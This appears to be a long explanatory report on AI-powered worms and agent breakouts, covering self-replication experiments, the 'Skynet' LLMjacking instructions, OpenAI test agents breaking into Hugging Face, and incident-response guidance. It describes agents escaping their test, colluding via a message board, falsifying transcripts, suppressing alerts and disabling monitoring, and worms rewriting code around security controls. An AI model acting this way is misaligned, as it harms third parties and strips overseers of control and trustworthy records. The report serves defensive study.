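Copies of the worm share stolen passwords and divide the targets among themselves. A copy on a machine with a GPU can run the language model locally, while copies on weaker devices, such as cameras, send their prompts to that machine. If it goes offline, the prompts go to another machine with a GPU.

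The researchers tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, desktop computers and small connected devices. They gave every machine at least one known flaw or careless setting, such as a default password. Each of the 15 runs started from one infected machine and lasted seven days without human help.

### Results on the 33 machines

On average, the worm found 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of itself on 20.4. The longest infection chains had seven generations.

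The study also says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but this figure comes from dividing by the number of flaws identified:

23.1 ÷ 31.3 ≈ 73.8%

It should be 70% of all 33 machines. The study's 61.8% figure for copies does use all 33. The error is small and doesn't change the conclusions.

Individual attacks often failed. The worm identified the right flaw in 82% of attempts, exploited it in 44%, and copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over. In about two-thirds of the failed exploits, the model chose a suitable method but wrote faulty code. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, multiplied the success rates of the three stages and got about 37% for a complete attack, using an average across machines for the middle stage. Using the 44% instead gives 39% if that rate already counts attempts that missed the flaw, and 32% if it doesn't.

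The worm made up for this by trying again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance, five attempts on the same machine would succeed

1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87%

of the time. In practice, whatever defeated one copy would often defeat the next, which is probably why about ten machines in an average run never came under the worm's full control.

The worm can also look up flaws that became public after the model's training. The researchers set up three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, including Dirty Frag, whose five-day embargo failed. The worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For Dirty Frag and one other flaw, it needed only one document containing public instructions for the attack.

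This weakens the MIT team's 1988 argument that turning a description of a worm into a new worm takes real skill. A model may now supply some of that skill. The Toronto test does not show how much, because the document already explained how to carry out the attack.

In the main runs, the worm had to break into the network's five GPU machines but did not have to set up the language model on them. The team had only 30 GPUs for all its experiments, so it ran the model on a shared pool that it provided. The researchers tested the setup step separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues accept that the main runs may make the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker who started with one GPU. They have good evidence for each part of a self-sustaining worm, but no main run included all the parts.

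### Keeping the worm in, and telling Canada first

When an attack failed, the worm sometimes rewrote its own code, in some cases to get around security controls on the machine it was using. The researchers therefore put every safeguard outside the infected machines, in the software that ran the virtual network. This software blocked outgoing traffic by default and provided stored copies of packages so that machines didn't have to download them from the Internet. Another safeguard kept the worm from starting outside the virtual network.

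The researchers didn't trust the worm's own logs, so they used separate programs to check each machine for a running copy. In the novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, Greg Burgess has no such check and wrongly takes his program's silence as proof that it has stopped running.

The usual form of coordinated disclosure didn't fit, because the flaws were already public and no company could patch the worm's method. Before publishing, Guan and colleagues consulted several university offices and informed the "appropriate national science, security and defence bodies" in Canada. Governments elsewhere had to wait for the public version, in which the team invites them to get in touch.

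The published study leaves out the name of the model, the tools the worm uses and much of the harness. The team won't release the worm's code, but the university is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request it for defensive work. The test network will be public.

Withholding the harness seems right, since the study's main finding is that the harness made a weak model dangerous. Withholding the model's name probably protects less, because an attacker could try the free models of that size one by one.

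Palisade Research, a group that tests dangerous AI capabilities, did release source code with its study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In the experiments, a model had to break into a computer through a flaw in a web application, steal credentials and install a working model there, together with its harness and instructions. This task included the step that the main Toronto runs left out. Qwen3.6-27B, a free model with 27 billion weights, succeeded in 33% of attempts on a single GPU.

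Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, but the weights it installed were those of a Qwen model. The next attack would therefore depend on Qwen's abilities. If Opus installed the 27-billion-weight model, and each model had one attempt, the chance of infecting two machines in a row would be

0.81 × 0.33 ≈ 27%

The strongest models are useful for starting an outbreak, but a worm cannot easily carry copies of them because their weights are secret and far too large for most computers.

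### Anthropic's television boxes

A company can closely monitor its few GPU machines, but millions of cheap household devices would be harder to monitor, so Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated whether a worm could run on those devices. They published their results for Anthropic on 12 October in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*.

The researchers first asked Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, to get a model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. The types tested included Apple computers, small Nvidia boards and one of Google's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Ordinary malware runs only on systems its author has prepared for, so a worm with this ability could run on many more types of hardware.

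When earlier copies of the model left notes for later ones, its success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% by the fifth, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. P-1 also passed on what it had learned to each new copy, and a real program could do this with plain text files.

In another experiment, the researchers ran a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights on 15 Android television boxes costing about $55 each. Even at half a byte per weight, the model needs 13 gigabytes of memory and each box has four, so each ran a small part of the model. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second.

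That is much faster than the seven minutes P-1 might have needed, but still very slow for an attacker. The Toronto worm asked its model hundreds of questions per target. If an attack took 300 answers of 500 tokens each, the boxes would need

300 × 500 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 385,000 seconds

or about four and a half days, without counting the time to read anything. A second copy of the model would also need another 15 boxes. The worm could save time by reusing one successful attack on identical boxes, but each new kind of device would mean another long wait.

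The last experiment tested whether a worm could spread between devices. The researchers placed an agent on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The agent had to find the others, transfer the files and start a model on each. GLM-5.2, a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. None of the other free models tested could finish without GLM-5.2 directing the work.

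This falls well short of a small model spreading by itself. The researchers had left a connection meant for software developers open without a password, so the agent didn't have to break in. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte, enough to fill the memory of at least 250 of the television boxes. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, on the eight devices, but itself ran on a separate server, and switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

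Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and say small replicators may be possible soon after. The Reuters summary in The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* went further, saying small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. But matching GLM-5.2 would only mean passing a test in which every device was open.

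### The "Skynet" instructions

On 21 October the security company Symantec described a criminal tool that uses other people's models to plan its attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), Symantec found the tool with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an AI service anyone could use without a password. During the summer, the tool's operators sent the decoy their full instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out.

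The instructions described about 74 tools. They directed the model to work for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, finding vulnerable computers, breaking in, stealing databases and passwords, and installing programs that mine cryptocurrency. The operators called this "Skynet" mode, the name of the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Other passages described password theft as ordinary programming work, in an attempt to keep the model from refusing.

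Security companies call the use of a stolen model "LLMjacking". The owner pays for the computing, and the attackers stay anonymous and avoid having their own accounts banned. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that researchers found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. About half could take actions as well as produce text. Ollama does not require a password unless the owner sets one up. Between March and May, Zenity Labs' sensors also recorded three other operators taking over exposed AI servers, one of whom tried to attack a French auction site.

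The honeypot's records are good evidence of what the Skynet operators wanted, but not of whether they succeeded, because it recorded their instructions without carrying them out. A day later it received a script for installing a mining program, apparently meant for camera servers, and did not run that either. The 127,000 requests it received cover all kinds of probing, mostly by people or programs looking for open AI services. One attacker can also use many addresses.

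TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* says that Symantec gives no number of attackers or victims. It also reports that the criminals stole login details, which a decoy that ran nothing could not have shown. iXBT Live's *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, citing The Register, reports that the researchers have no evidence that anyone has used the tool in large attacks.

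Skynet may not strictly be a worm. It was supposed to leave cryptocurrency miners on infected machines, and the published accounts don't describe it installing copies of itself. But it was also supposed to look for more open AI services and leaked keys, so each break-in could provide computing power for the next.

A worm that uses exposed services or stolen keys should be easier to contain than the Toronto worm, because no company can shut off model weights that already run on an infected machine. The owner of an exposed service can add a password, take it off the public Internet and set a spending limit, and an AI company can cancel a stolen key. But it would be difficult to get the owners of 175,000 servers to act, and many of them, like the owners of computers infected with Conficker, probably don't know they have a problem.

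Symantec captured the instructions in the summer and published its findings in the autumn. The delay probably did little harm, because the main advice to owners was to close their open servers, and researchers had already counted those servers early in the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that none of the techniques was new.

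### Would such a worm survive on a real network?

Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, called Anthropic's study "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' own software started the agents, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines had no password (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). He is right that the experiment does not show a small model spreading. His objection to the instructions is weaker, because a criminal would also tell a worm to spread.

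The best evidence that real networks are harder to attack comes from an attacker's own records. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found them because the attacker's AI agent had set up a file server incorrectly and exposed the whole operation, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026). The agent used Hermes Agent, the program that had partly resisted AgentWorm, with a DeepSeek model. None of its attacks succeeded. In one session it found 84 servers running a program with a serious known flaw, but only one looked vulnerable, and the attack failed because that server lacked a necessary setting.

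The table compares this with the laboratory tests.

| Case | How difficult it was to get in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's network test | A connection open to anyone, without a password | GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials |
| Toronto worm | A known flaw on every machine and no security software | 44% of attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded |
| Palisade's tests | A flaw in a web application | 6–33% of attempts succeeded with Qwen models, and 33–81% with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 |
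| Agent found by Unit 42 | Real servers on the Internet | No successful break-ins |

The attacker also worked by hand against more than 460 systems and got into three, or about 0.65%. This gives a rough idea of how much the density of vulnerable machines matters. Suppose an infected machine attacked two others a day and the owner took ten days to clean it. With Clark's 37% success rate, the reproduction number would be

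2 × 0.37 × 10 = 7.4

but with a success rate of 0.65% it would be

2 × 0.0065 × 10 = 0.13

and the outbreak would die out. A worm could do better by scanning many machines and attacking only the promising ones, as the agent did when it discarded 83 of the 84 servers. A company's internal network is also usually softer than the systems it exposes to the Internet, so the low figure may not apply once a worm is inside.

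Other attackers have done better with AI. The CyberWire reports that Google's threat researchers saw a criminal use AI agents to build and launch a campaign in less than six hours. The campaign then collected thousands of passwords and other credentials. Guan and colleagues cite an agent called ARTEMIS that outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a large organisation's live network. These cases show that agents can succeed against real systems. However, neither case involved a worm, and ARTEMIS relied on large commercial models, whose owners can cut off access.

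Most attacks use published flaws, missing updates and careless settings, so people who expect such worms soon don't need to assume that models will discover unknown flaws. Guan and colleagues argue that a small model with the right harness can already exploit many of these common weaknesses. If so, Anthropic's forecast could be too cautious, because a better harness might close the gap before small models improve. The forecast could also be too bold, because it extends a past trend and leaves out the work of breaking in.

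A worm that runs on GPUs inside a badly protected company seems possible now, at least for a skilled group. A worm on television boxes still looks too slow to be worth an attacker's effort. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, published on 31 October, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat "less novel than it seems". By that date, nobody seems to have shown a small model completing Anthropic's whole sequence on cheap devices.

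### What favours the defenders

The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of the network, spreading to roughly three machines a day, whereas Morris's worm spread across the country in a night. A company infected with the Toronto worm would have time to investigate a strange alert, shut off the affected machines and warn other companies, though faster chips and models will leave less time.

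Zhou and Freeman expect the number of household devices infected by a worm to double in a few days, while Digital Trends puts the doubling time at about one day. Growing from one device to a million takes about 20 doublings, or about 60 days at three days per doubling and 20 days at one. Security companies would have a reasonable chance of noticing the worm before it spread that far. Removing it from devices that nobody maintains would be much harder, as the people who fought Conficker found.

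Large files help less than one might expect. At 100 million bits per second, a terabyte takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds

or about 22 hours, and a company should notice a transfer of that size. A model with 9 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes only six minutes. A television box may download as much for one film. The worm could also fetch the weights from a public site instead of sending them between victims. A company could block model-sharing sites for machines that have no reason to use them, and an unexpected model running on a camera server or an office printer would be a good reason for an alert.

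The Toronto worm used only known flaws, so ordinary maintenance would have blocked many of its ways into machines. No single patch would stop it, because it can try another method, but each patch leaves it with fewer machines to infect. It also reused stolen passwords, which software updates can't prevent, but changing the passwords quickly would.

The 33 machines could all reach each other, which Guan and colleagues describe as a worst case. Segmentation means dividing a network into parts and blocking most of the traffic between them. If the company had divided its machines into six groups, an infected machine could have reached at most five others. Real companies have to leave some connections open, such as those to a shared mail server, and these need the closest monitoring. Matsuoka agrees that segmentation, patching, isolating machines and revoking credentials would still stop this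 kind of worm. He thinks the experiment is stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it could stay hidden.

The researchers deliberately built the Toronto worm without the ability to hide. It contacted its other copies through unusual network ports and added its own login keys to machines. A criminal version might delete logs and imitate normal traffic, so defenders should not rely on unusual ports or new login keys to detect it. It would still need a lot of computing power, which is difficult to hide from someone who regularly checks GPU activity.

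Defenders can warn people about an ordinary worm by naming the flaw to patch, but a worm that carries or hijacks a language model may use a different flaw on every machine. A useful warning would have to describe the worm's behaviour and list the computers it contacts. Publishing that list may lead the attacker to switch to others, but it gives other attackers little help.

Only five of the 33 machines in the Toronto network had GPUs. A company that found this worm should probably isolate those five first and block outgoing connections from the rest. The copies on cameras and other small devices would then be unable to reach a model, and responders could clean them gradually.

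## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can write working attacks on software. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI learned of its part in the break-in a week after it ended.

No outsider had hijacked OpenAI's agents, so the case is not evidence that this is possible. The agents recruited each other through an improvised message board, which resembles the spread of a prompt worm, but no worm was involved. They found the board themselves, and some read it and refused to join. There is also no sign of a dormant implant, since OpenAI traces the behaviour to training that had rewarded cheating. The response is still worth studying because Hugging Face had to fight the intruders without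 knowing any of this, and both companies later published what they had known and when.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the Internet | |
| 27 June | Responders investigate an alert and let the test continue | |
| 4–7 July | The agents cause an outage, staff rebuild the damaged service, and testing resumes | |
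| 11–13 July | Nobody notices the attack | Agents break into production servers |
| 16 July | | The company publishes a notice |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face whether the incident affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | An alert leads responders to stop the test | |
| 20 July | Staff ask Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials | Staff reply that they have already replaced some of them |
| 21 July | The company says publicly that its models were responsible | |

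### Missed signs and a partial clean-up

The alert of 27 June came from a security tool that had detected agents probing OpenAI's research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

A week later the agents overloaded the same service, which supplied them with software packages. Responders found an administrator account that the agents had created, along with other evidence of a break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported a flaw to its developer. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had Internet access again minutes after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC).

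The rebuild repaired the service but did not remove the cause, because OpenAI kept giving the same test to the same kind of agent. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July response did not know about the board or why it mattered. The team that saw it in May and the responders who found it in June did know, but the information apparently never reached the people who decided to restart testing.

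Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote "should have". "Should have" seems right, at least for 5 July, when responders already had evidence that the agents had taken over an internal service.

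### How Hugging Face contained the attack

The agents got into Hugging Face through the software that processes datasets uploaded by users. They obtained the first secrets early on Saturday 11 July. Once they could run commands on one server, they needed less than 13 hours to gain high-level access to several groups of servers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July. A language model that sorts security signals had helped connect several of them. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the company down.

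Hugging Face's staff fixed the flaws in the dataset software, removed the attackers' access and rebuilt the affected servers. They revoked the credentials they knew the attackers had reached, then began replacing others as a precaution. This was wise because the agents had used public datasets on Hugging Face to pass orders and stolen material to each other. The agents encrypted some of it, but other people could in principle have copied the rest, as with the credentials that the Nx malware posted on GitHub.

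Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside server they had used as a base. Its technical timeline, which skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes at length, reconstructs about 17,600 actions over roughly 108 hours:

17,600 ÷ 108 ≈ 163 an hour

Reading all the actions at one minute each would take more than seven 40-hour weeks. Most of the actions had failed, and the few that succeeded were hard to find among them.

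### Commercial models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial AI models. The logs contained real attack commands and malicious code, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one.

The company turned to GLM-5.2, the free model that did best in Anthropic's replication tests, and ran it on its own computers. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, including the live credentials in it, inside the company.

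Hugging Face therefore advises other organisations to choose and test, before an incident, a capable model that they can run themselves. It does not want providers to drop their safeguards. SANS, a security training organisation, agrees and adds that a process for asking a provider for an exception is no substitute for a tested model.

That advice is easier for Hugging Face to follow than for most companies. GLM-5.2 is too large for ordinary computers, and Hugging Face does not say whether a smaller model would have been good enough. A small company could arrange approved access to a commercial model in advance, like the access OpenAI arranged for Hugging Face after the attack. This would prevent most refusals, but the company would still have to send its logs to an outsider. In July, that outsider could have been OpenAI, before anyone knew that the attackers were OpenAI's agents.

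The rest of Hugging Face's advice is more conventional: credentials that expire quickly, narrow permissions, strict isolation for tests of dangerous models, and detection that can connect weak signals from different systems. SANS also recommends decoys. Because no employee has a reason to use a fake password, its use can trigger a clear alarm even among thousands of failed attempts.

### Credentials that no longer worked

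On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact a day earlier, based on a talk by OpenAI.) At the time, neither company realised that the attackers had come from OpenAI.

Two days later, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of internal credentials. Responders linked it to ExploitGym but not to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found credentials for Hugging Face in files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They asked Hugging Face to revoke these credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intrusion into its own systems. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account, so the two companies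 had been investigating the same attack.

They might have made the connection on 17 July if Hugging Face had already found the server's name and mentioned it. Its public notice listed no addresses or account names. Publishing them might have warned the attackers, but Hugging Face could have shared them privately with the large AI companies, which could then have searched their own records.

The lost days mattered because agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, some of them got back into the package service using key material that earlier agents had left there. The security alert came at 12:03. OpenAI's log has a 14:43 entry for the theft of credentials that gave the agents access to 956 secrets. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

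OpenAI has since told responders to pause a run if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If this rule had been in place on 19 July, it could have stopped the agents about two hours before that theft. It might not have helped on 27 June, when the responders knew the alert was genuine but still judged the activity acceptable.

OpenAI also says its current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI tested the monitors on an attack it already understood, after using that knowledge to improve them.

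Stopping the models took longer than stopping the test. In the early hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything using the family of research models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found another copy from that family still in use. A company that may have to withdraw a model quickly needs an up-to-date list of where it is running.

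### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the internal network and the staff messaging system, as well as dozens of keys to other companies' services. The notice of 16 July had mentioned only "several credentials", but it also said the assessment was unfinished.

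*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later finding that the agents accessed customer content in only five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related test. The agents also read some technical records of customers' searches. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered public models or datasets, and its published packages were clean.

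One agent changed the code in a private repository and proposed the change for inclusion, which set off an automatic build job. Somebody or something closed the proposal, and the change never reached a release. Users may have been lucky, because a release could have spread the intrusion to them through an official update, as happened with the malicious versions of Nx.

OpenAI says the incident affected none of its own customers' data. On 28 July, a week after its first statement, the company disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

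### The August reports

That first statement was prompt, but it left out the earlier signs and the July outage. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but did not say when it would be published. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million of computing power for defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI described the outage in a conference talk on 5 August and published its 37-page report on 26 August.

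Outside researchers published their own 91-page report the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of these joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part.

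OpenAI's report says that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's blog post supports much of this and adds that its scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Hugging Face could not have learned of the agents' interest in the scorer from the stolen files, which suggested only that somebody wanted the solutions.

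The researchers also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the falsification attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors ultimately read. The two statements may concern different records. Investigators should still prefer records that an agent cannot edit, as the Toronto researchers did.

METR took no payment, though the researchers used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts. The bigger limitation is that they concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or check the claims in OpenAI's own report. The account of what OpenAI's staff noticed in May, June and July, and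 what they did about it, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's notice

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role in the intrusion on the day it found the connection, and told the public a day later. It was slower to report that its agents had accessed a Medicare portal in June. It found out in August and told the government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later.

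A company may need time to work out what its agents did. The owner of a system can often find out faster from its own logs, but it has no reason to look until someone tells it. OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face, on 20 July, was only a request to revoke some credentials. OpenAI sent it before understanding what had happened, and found out from the reply. A similarly tentative message about the portal in August could have let the government begin its own checks weeks earlier.

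Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement, that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. One model's malicious package on PyPI ran on 15 systems. Hugging Face had detected its intruders and disclosed the intrusion within days, but a victim that doesn't notice a break-in depends on the AI company to find and report it.

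### Inquiries and California's lawsuit

Schneier asked in August why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. A jury convicted Morris under that law in 1990. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter other people's computers without permission, but not that he intended to cause damage.

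Morris wrote his program to enter those computers, whereas OpenAI apparently did not intend its agents to leave the test. That difference would make a prosecution difficult. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins notes in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence requires someone to hack knowingly.

Not all civil cases and official inquiries depend on that kind of intent. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September. On 30 September an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). That investigation reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its role.

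California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in October and sued it on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because the possible harm to the public outweighs the value of unsafe tests. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

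Bonta says the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents. These are cases in which OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents during tests, and not all of them were attacks on outsiders. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. The alert of 27 June and the break-in discovered on 5 July are strong evidence for his claim. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This supports rules covering the whole industry, but it does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

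Much of the public evidence against OpenAI comes from its own report, so the suit could discourage other companies from publishing as much. Wijk and colleagues say a related worry influenced some of their editing decisions in their report. But the suit also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, and a company that published nothing would be more open to that charge.

California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted every one of the 80 incidents as a single violation by both named OpenAI entities, the total would be

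80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could reach a much higher figure by counting misleading statements separately, and California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November.

An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties. California is asking for secure test environments and monitoring. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. An order would therefore need to require monitors that the agents cannot access.

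## Emergency plans and reporting duties

OpenAI and Hugging Face worked on the same attack for days before either realised that the other was working on it too. A prompt worm in a widely used assistant could involve thousands of companies, most of which have never dealt with each other.

Suppose one provider runs an email assistant for 50,000 companies. A worm arrives in an email, the assistant saves it to memory, and every reply the assistant sends carries a copy. Nobody has documented such an outbreak outside a laboratory, but the scenario is a useful test of existing plans. There is fairly detailed guidance for a single company, and a voluntary scheme for companies to share information with each other. For a worldwide emergency, the published options are desperate measures.

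### Saving the evidence

NIST changed its general guidance on incident response because incidents have changed. Nelson and colleagues write that incidents were relatively rare when NIST wrote the previous edition in 2012, and responders usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new edition leaves out step-by-step procedures because they vary too much and go out of date too quickly.

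The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) supplies some of those steps for AI. It recommends that companies log the prompts, the documents the assistant retrieved, the tools it called, the model's version and its exact output. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so responders can't recover a lost output by asking again. In the worm scenario, the record of retrieved documents would be especially useful because it would show which email led to which reply, so responders could follow the worm from one mailbox to the next.

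The framework accepts that companies cannot store everything. But a company with 1,000 employees, each making 100 requests a day with 50 kilobytes of text, would produce only

1,000 × 100 × 50 kilobytes = 5 gigabytes

a day, or 450 gigabytes in 90 days, which fits on an ordinary disk. Privacy is probably the bigger problem. The logs would contain passages from a great many confidential emails, and an attacker who stole them would have everything in one place.

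The framework also tells responders to make forensic copies before they contain an incident. This could be expensive with a worm. If 1,000 assistants have the worm, each infects another every two days on average, and copying the evidence takes four hours, the delay causes

1,000 × 0.5 × 4/24 ≈ 83

new infections. A company can avoid most of these by blocking outgoing messages first, which destroys no evidence, then copying the memory and logs, and only then clearing them.

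The framework recommends that responders use AI to sort and summarise the evidence, but warns that attackers can target the analysis tools too, and suggests running them in an isolated environment. That warning deserves more prominence, because evidence of a prompt worm includes the malicious prompt itself, which could compromise an AI tool that reads it.

Another suggestion is to use material from incidents in later training. A model might learn to resist the worm from examples of the right response. Raw logs of successful infections would be poor training material because they show a model obeying the worm.

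### One company's response

A company needs to know in advance who may switch the assistant off. In the framework's sample table of responsibilities, an AI engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, the lawyers give advice and the communications staff are informed. The coalition expects companies to adapt the table, and they should adapt it so that an engineer on duty at night can block outgoing messages without waiting for a lawyer.

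The right measure depends on how the assistant works. If the assistant has a memory, the framework recommends resetting the memory and isolating sessions. If it retrieves documents, responders should quarantine the source. If it can act, they should disable its tools. An email assistant needs all of these measures.

For a basic chatbot, the framework also suggests lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model varies its wording. Lowering it seems unlikely to stop a worm and might help the worm copy itself accurately. In the AgentWorm experiments, the worm weakened along chains of chat messages as each model reworded it.

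The framework includes sample procedures that software can partly automate. In the procedure for prompt injection, the software looks for known malicious wording and then checks how it arrived. It suspends the session if a user typed the wording, filters the retrieved document if the wording came from one, and disables the agent if the wording was in the agent's configuration. The software then alerts security staff and logs the incident.

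This would deal with an ordinary prompt injection, but for a worm, responders must also find everyone who received a message from the assistant after the infection. Nelson and colleagues explain that if responders check only the systems they know an attacker targeted, the incident may continue elsewhere without their knowledge.

Outsiders may notice a compromise before the company does. Nelson and colleagues advise giving them a way to report possible incidents, including attacks by the company's own systems. For an email worm, the first sign could easily be a customer asking why a reply about an invoice ends with strange instructions. The company should direct that complaint to a person, since an infected assistant might otherwise answer it.

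### Restoring a known good system

Deleting the email that carries the worm may not remove the worm from the assistant. Many assistants search an index that stores the text of each passage alongside an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. The index can keep a passage after the original is deleted. The coalition therefore advises companies to remove poisoned data and rebuild the embeddings.

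It also recommends rolling back to a secure version of the model if an attacker has altered it. This worm would leave the weights unchanged, so a rollback would waste time unless responders had another reason to suspect the weights. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025) announced a companion paper on digitally signing model files and their accompanying records. A signature shows that a file has not changed since its publisher signed it, but not that the file was clean when it was signed.

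Before the assistant returns to service, the framework wants responders to try to reproduce the attack. One failed attempt proves little, because prompt injections do not work every time. If the worm still succeeded in 20% of attempts, ten tests would all fail to trigger it

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

of the time. With 30 tests the figure falls to about 0.1%. The team should run these tests on an isolated copy with invented contacts.

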